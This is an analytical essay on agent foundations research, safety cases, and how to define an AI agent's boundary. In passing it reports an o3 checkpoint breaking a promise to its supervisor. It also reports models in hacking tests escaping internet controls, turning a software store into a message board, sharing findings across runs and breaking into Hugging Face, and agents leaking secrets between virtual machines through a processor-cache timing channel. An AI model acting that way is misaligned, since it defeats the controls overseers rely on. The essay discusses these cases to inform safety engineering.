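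Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey estimated that a mature theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping if little other safety research took place, and about a 10% chance once other research was taken into account. Dewey still favoured funding some of the work, because nobody else was likely to fund it.

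Soares replied that an advanced AI would not need a proof of safety to be worth running. A design with a serious flaw would most likely not work, or it might be so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. Soares thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, and offered Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents. He also said that a research problem usually has no simple link to a failure that solving it would prevent. MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the world will have to deal with it, and because builders who understand that reasoning are better able to direct it.

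This is a reasonable account of basic research. But Dewey made testable guesses, and they have held up fairly well. Language models did learn to reason largely from human writing. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models "pretty well aligned", though he is still very worried about later ones. Dewey also expected that if a lack of theory exposed people to unknown problems, some would appear early, in weaker systems. The o3 checkpoint that usually broke its promise to a supervisor looks like an example, and researchers found it by experiment. It also shows the limits of Dewey's preferred approach, since reinforcement learning can reward steps that nobody would have endorsed. Dewey conceded, too, that some failures may appear only in systems powerful enough to hide them until it is too late.

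### Four things the theory might be for

Dewey and Soares partly disagreed about what the theory was supposed to do. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that supporters had given different accounts of its purpose, often without distinguishing them, and sorted these accounts into four cases.

| Case | How the theory would help | What a critic can deny |
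|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | It explains some possible failures, such as those due to a flawed decision procedure | That this outweighs any help it gives to people building more powerful AI |
| Deconfusion | It gives builders clearer concepts, even if no exact theory results | That rough concepts can guide work on real systems |
| Precise specification | It lets someone build at least one safe agent from the theory | That an exact theory exists, or that anyone could put it into practice |
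| Prediction | It tells people roughly how any given agent will behave | That one theory could cover every agent |

MIRI's researchers mostly argued for deconfusion, while some critics seem to have had prediction in mind, which is much harder. Precise specification needs a theory that covers one agent, while prediction needs one that covers all agents, including networks that nobody can read. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for prediction, but Wentworth is working towards it. He compares the theory it needs to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws of single particles, though in practice people can't predict much about a gas without it.

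Every case except incidental utility also assumes that research on machine learning systems won't be enough to make AI safe. A critic who expects that research to succeed can therefore accept every theorem about agents and still deny that builders need them. A commenter on Rice's earlier post about highly reliable agent design (HRAD), *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, suggested starting from everything mainstream researchers will have learned by the time they can build general AI, then asking for the smallest addition that would let them build it safely. A topic is worth studying now if it is likely to be in that addition. This seems the right test, because even a true and elegant theory can fail it.

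Precise specification now looks the least relevant of the four. Companies are reaching powerful AI by training neural networks, and MIRI's search for a different foundation had largely failed by 2020. To help with the systems people are building, the theory has to clarify concepts or make predictions.

### Where does the system end?

Before releasing an advanced system, a developer may have to convince others that it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and some researchers want AI companies to adopt them.

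Long (2026), who is a doctoral student with the safety engineers at the University of York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI faces the questions that agent foundations researchers study. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, then describe the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. For the parcel robot, the boundary might include the robot, its software and its charger but not the lift, and the conditions might be dry indoor floors on one site.

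An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why an agent's boundary is harder to draw for AI. During tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls blocking their internet access. They turned an internal software store into a message board, shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent in this case was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools and memory, or the whole cluster.

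Whether a safety case treats each run as its own system can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose an escape takes three separate discoveries, and each run has a 1% chance of making each one. A single run then has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so with 1,000 isolated runs the chance that any of them escapes is about 0.1%. If the runs share what they find, the chance is over 99.9%, but a safety case that treated each run as its own system would still put it at 0.1%.

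*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers first ask how each part of a system could cause a disaster alone, and then how the parts could cause one together. The second step requires knowing how the parts can interact. In *Import AI 478*, Jack Clark (2026) describes a later OpenAI exercise in which agents had to pass secrets between separate virtual machines without a network or any shared files they could write to. They succeeded by using the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. One agent pushed selected data out of the cache, and another timed how long the data took to reload.

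Theorists have worked on boundaries too. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch builds a definition on the Markov blanket, a set of variables B that screens off the inside of a system, I, from the outside, O:

P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) · P(O | B)

Once someone knows B, the inside carries no further information about the outside. The two virtual machines were not separate systems by this definition, because the listed connections between them left out the cache. With the definition, one can say exactly what the engineers got wrong, as supporters of deconfusion hope. But it would not have led anyone to check the cache. OpenAI found that channel by setting its agents to search for one.

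Operating conditions can be similarly hard to specify. The parcel robot can't leave its site, so its designers can list what it will meet there, but an agent with internet access can get itself into conditions that nobody described. Safety engineers also usually consider harm from intended use and set aside deliberate attacks, but an AI agent might itself be the attacker.

### Particular answers

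An engineer can reply that nobody needs to know what an agent is in general to build safe AI. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* takes this approach, using the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donor records. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, that doesn't show a leak is impossible. An agent that leaked on 0.03% of requests would pass every test about one time in 20, and would leak about 300 times in a million requests. More tests would narrow the range of plausible leak rates, provided they resembled real use. The charity could also withhold any record the agent doesn't need, and then the agent couldn't leak that record, whatever its goals are and however anyone defines an agent.

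This is often the best answer available, and it needs no theory of agents. It gets weaker as people give agents more access and as agents get better at finding channels like the cache.

Developers then need an argument about what the agent will try to do, and even that argument can be quite specific. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) concerns a system trained to argue before a judge. The case rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that its job tolerates some errors. A theorist could help with the claim that good debaters are mostly honest, because it is about incentives, but whether the system stays honest depends on how it learns.

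Safety researchers often ask theorists about mechanism, which is closer to that last question. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), for example, wants to know which training methods and network designs favour helpful behaviour over deceptive behaviour. It also wants theorists to close the gap between their models of training and what engineers really do.

Long's argument therefore seems right about the questions but doesn't show that developers need general answers to them. A developer has to decide where one system ends, but can get that right by careful investigation, without a definition that also covers bacteria and companies. The case for a general answer is stronger if systems change faster than people can investigate them one at a time. Even an incomplete safety case may help with this. Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most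 of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking, which supporters of deconfusion also promise.

### When proofs are cheap

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, which ought to help a field that relies on proofs. Clark reports that Resolution, an AI safety start-up, had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of a major result in geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. One researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, then put another agent in charge of carrying it out. The job took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000, and produced some 600,000 lines.

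Resolution wanted the result for singular learning theory, which relates how a network generalises to the shape of its error near the best settings of the weights. Suppose a network has one weight, w. If its error is w², the error stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of zero. If the error is w⁴, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero, so a random search is ten times as likely to find an error that low. With many weights the shape can be very complicated, and Hironaka's theorem lets mathematicians simplify it enough to measure the size of the low-error region. Resolution has already used its library to extend parts of the theory, and hopes eventually to shape how models learn. Like UK AISI's questions, singular learning theory is about learning, not agents.

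The agents were also following an existing proof of a statement that people already understood. Agent foundations researchers seldom have either a proof to follow or a statement they understand that well, and the agent structure problem had neither in 2024. Many of the field's proofs are short once someone has found the right set-up, as with Payor's lemma and Tarsney's results on power. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky, who expects the ideas that carry over to real AI to have "very simple cores" that take about three paragraphs to explain. If he is right, a shortage of long proofs has not held the field back.

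Faster proofs can still speed up the search for definitions, because theorists often discover that a definition is bad by deriving something absurd from it. The first design for a program that approves successors looked sensible until someone worked out that it could not approve a copy of itself. Suppose a project takes ten months, with three spent on proofs and seven on definitions. If proofs took no time, the project would take seven months. If half of the time on definitions had been spent on ideas that a quick proof would have ruled out, it would take three and a half.

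AI might help to invent the definitions too, but a proof checker can't verify that a definition captures what people meant by it. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) relies heavily on AI systems that do alignment research, and plans to discuss how to build ones that are good at "human-like philosophy". The theory was supposed to give people a reason to trust such systems, so they would need some other reason until it was developed. Tests on weaker systems might provide one, as Dewey hoped.

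There may not be much time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that MIRI's researchers could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, and they call for governments to intervene. MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024 because of the same worry about time.

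AI can speed up work on the theory, but it also speeds up the building of more powerful AI. Suppose that without AI's help, the theory would take ten more years and superintelligence five. If AI makes both five times as fast, they take two years and one year, and the theory is still late. In this example, the theory arrives first only if AI speeds it up more than twice as much as it speeds up the building. Theorists don't have to wait for new data centres, which helps them, but they are held back because nobody can automatically check their definitions. Slowing down the builders would also help the theory arrive first, so someone who thinks the theory is essential has a good reason to work first on a treaty to do that.
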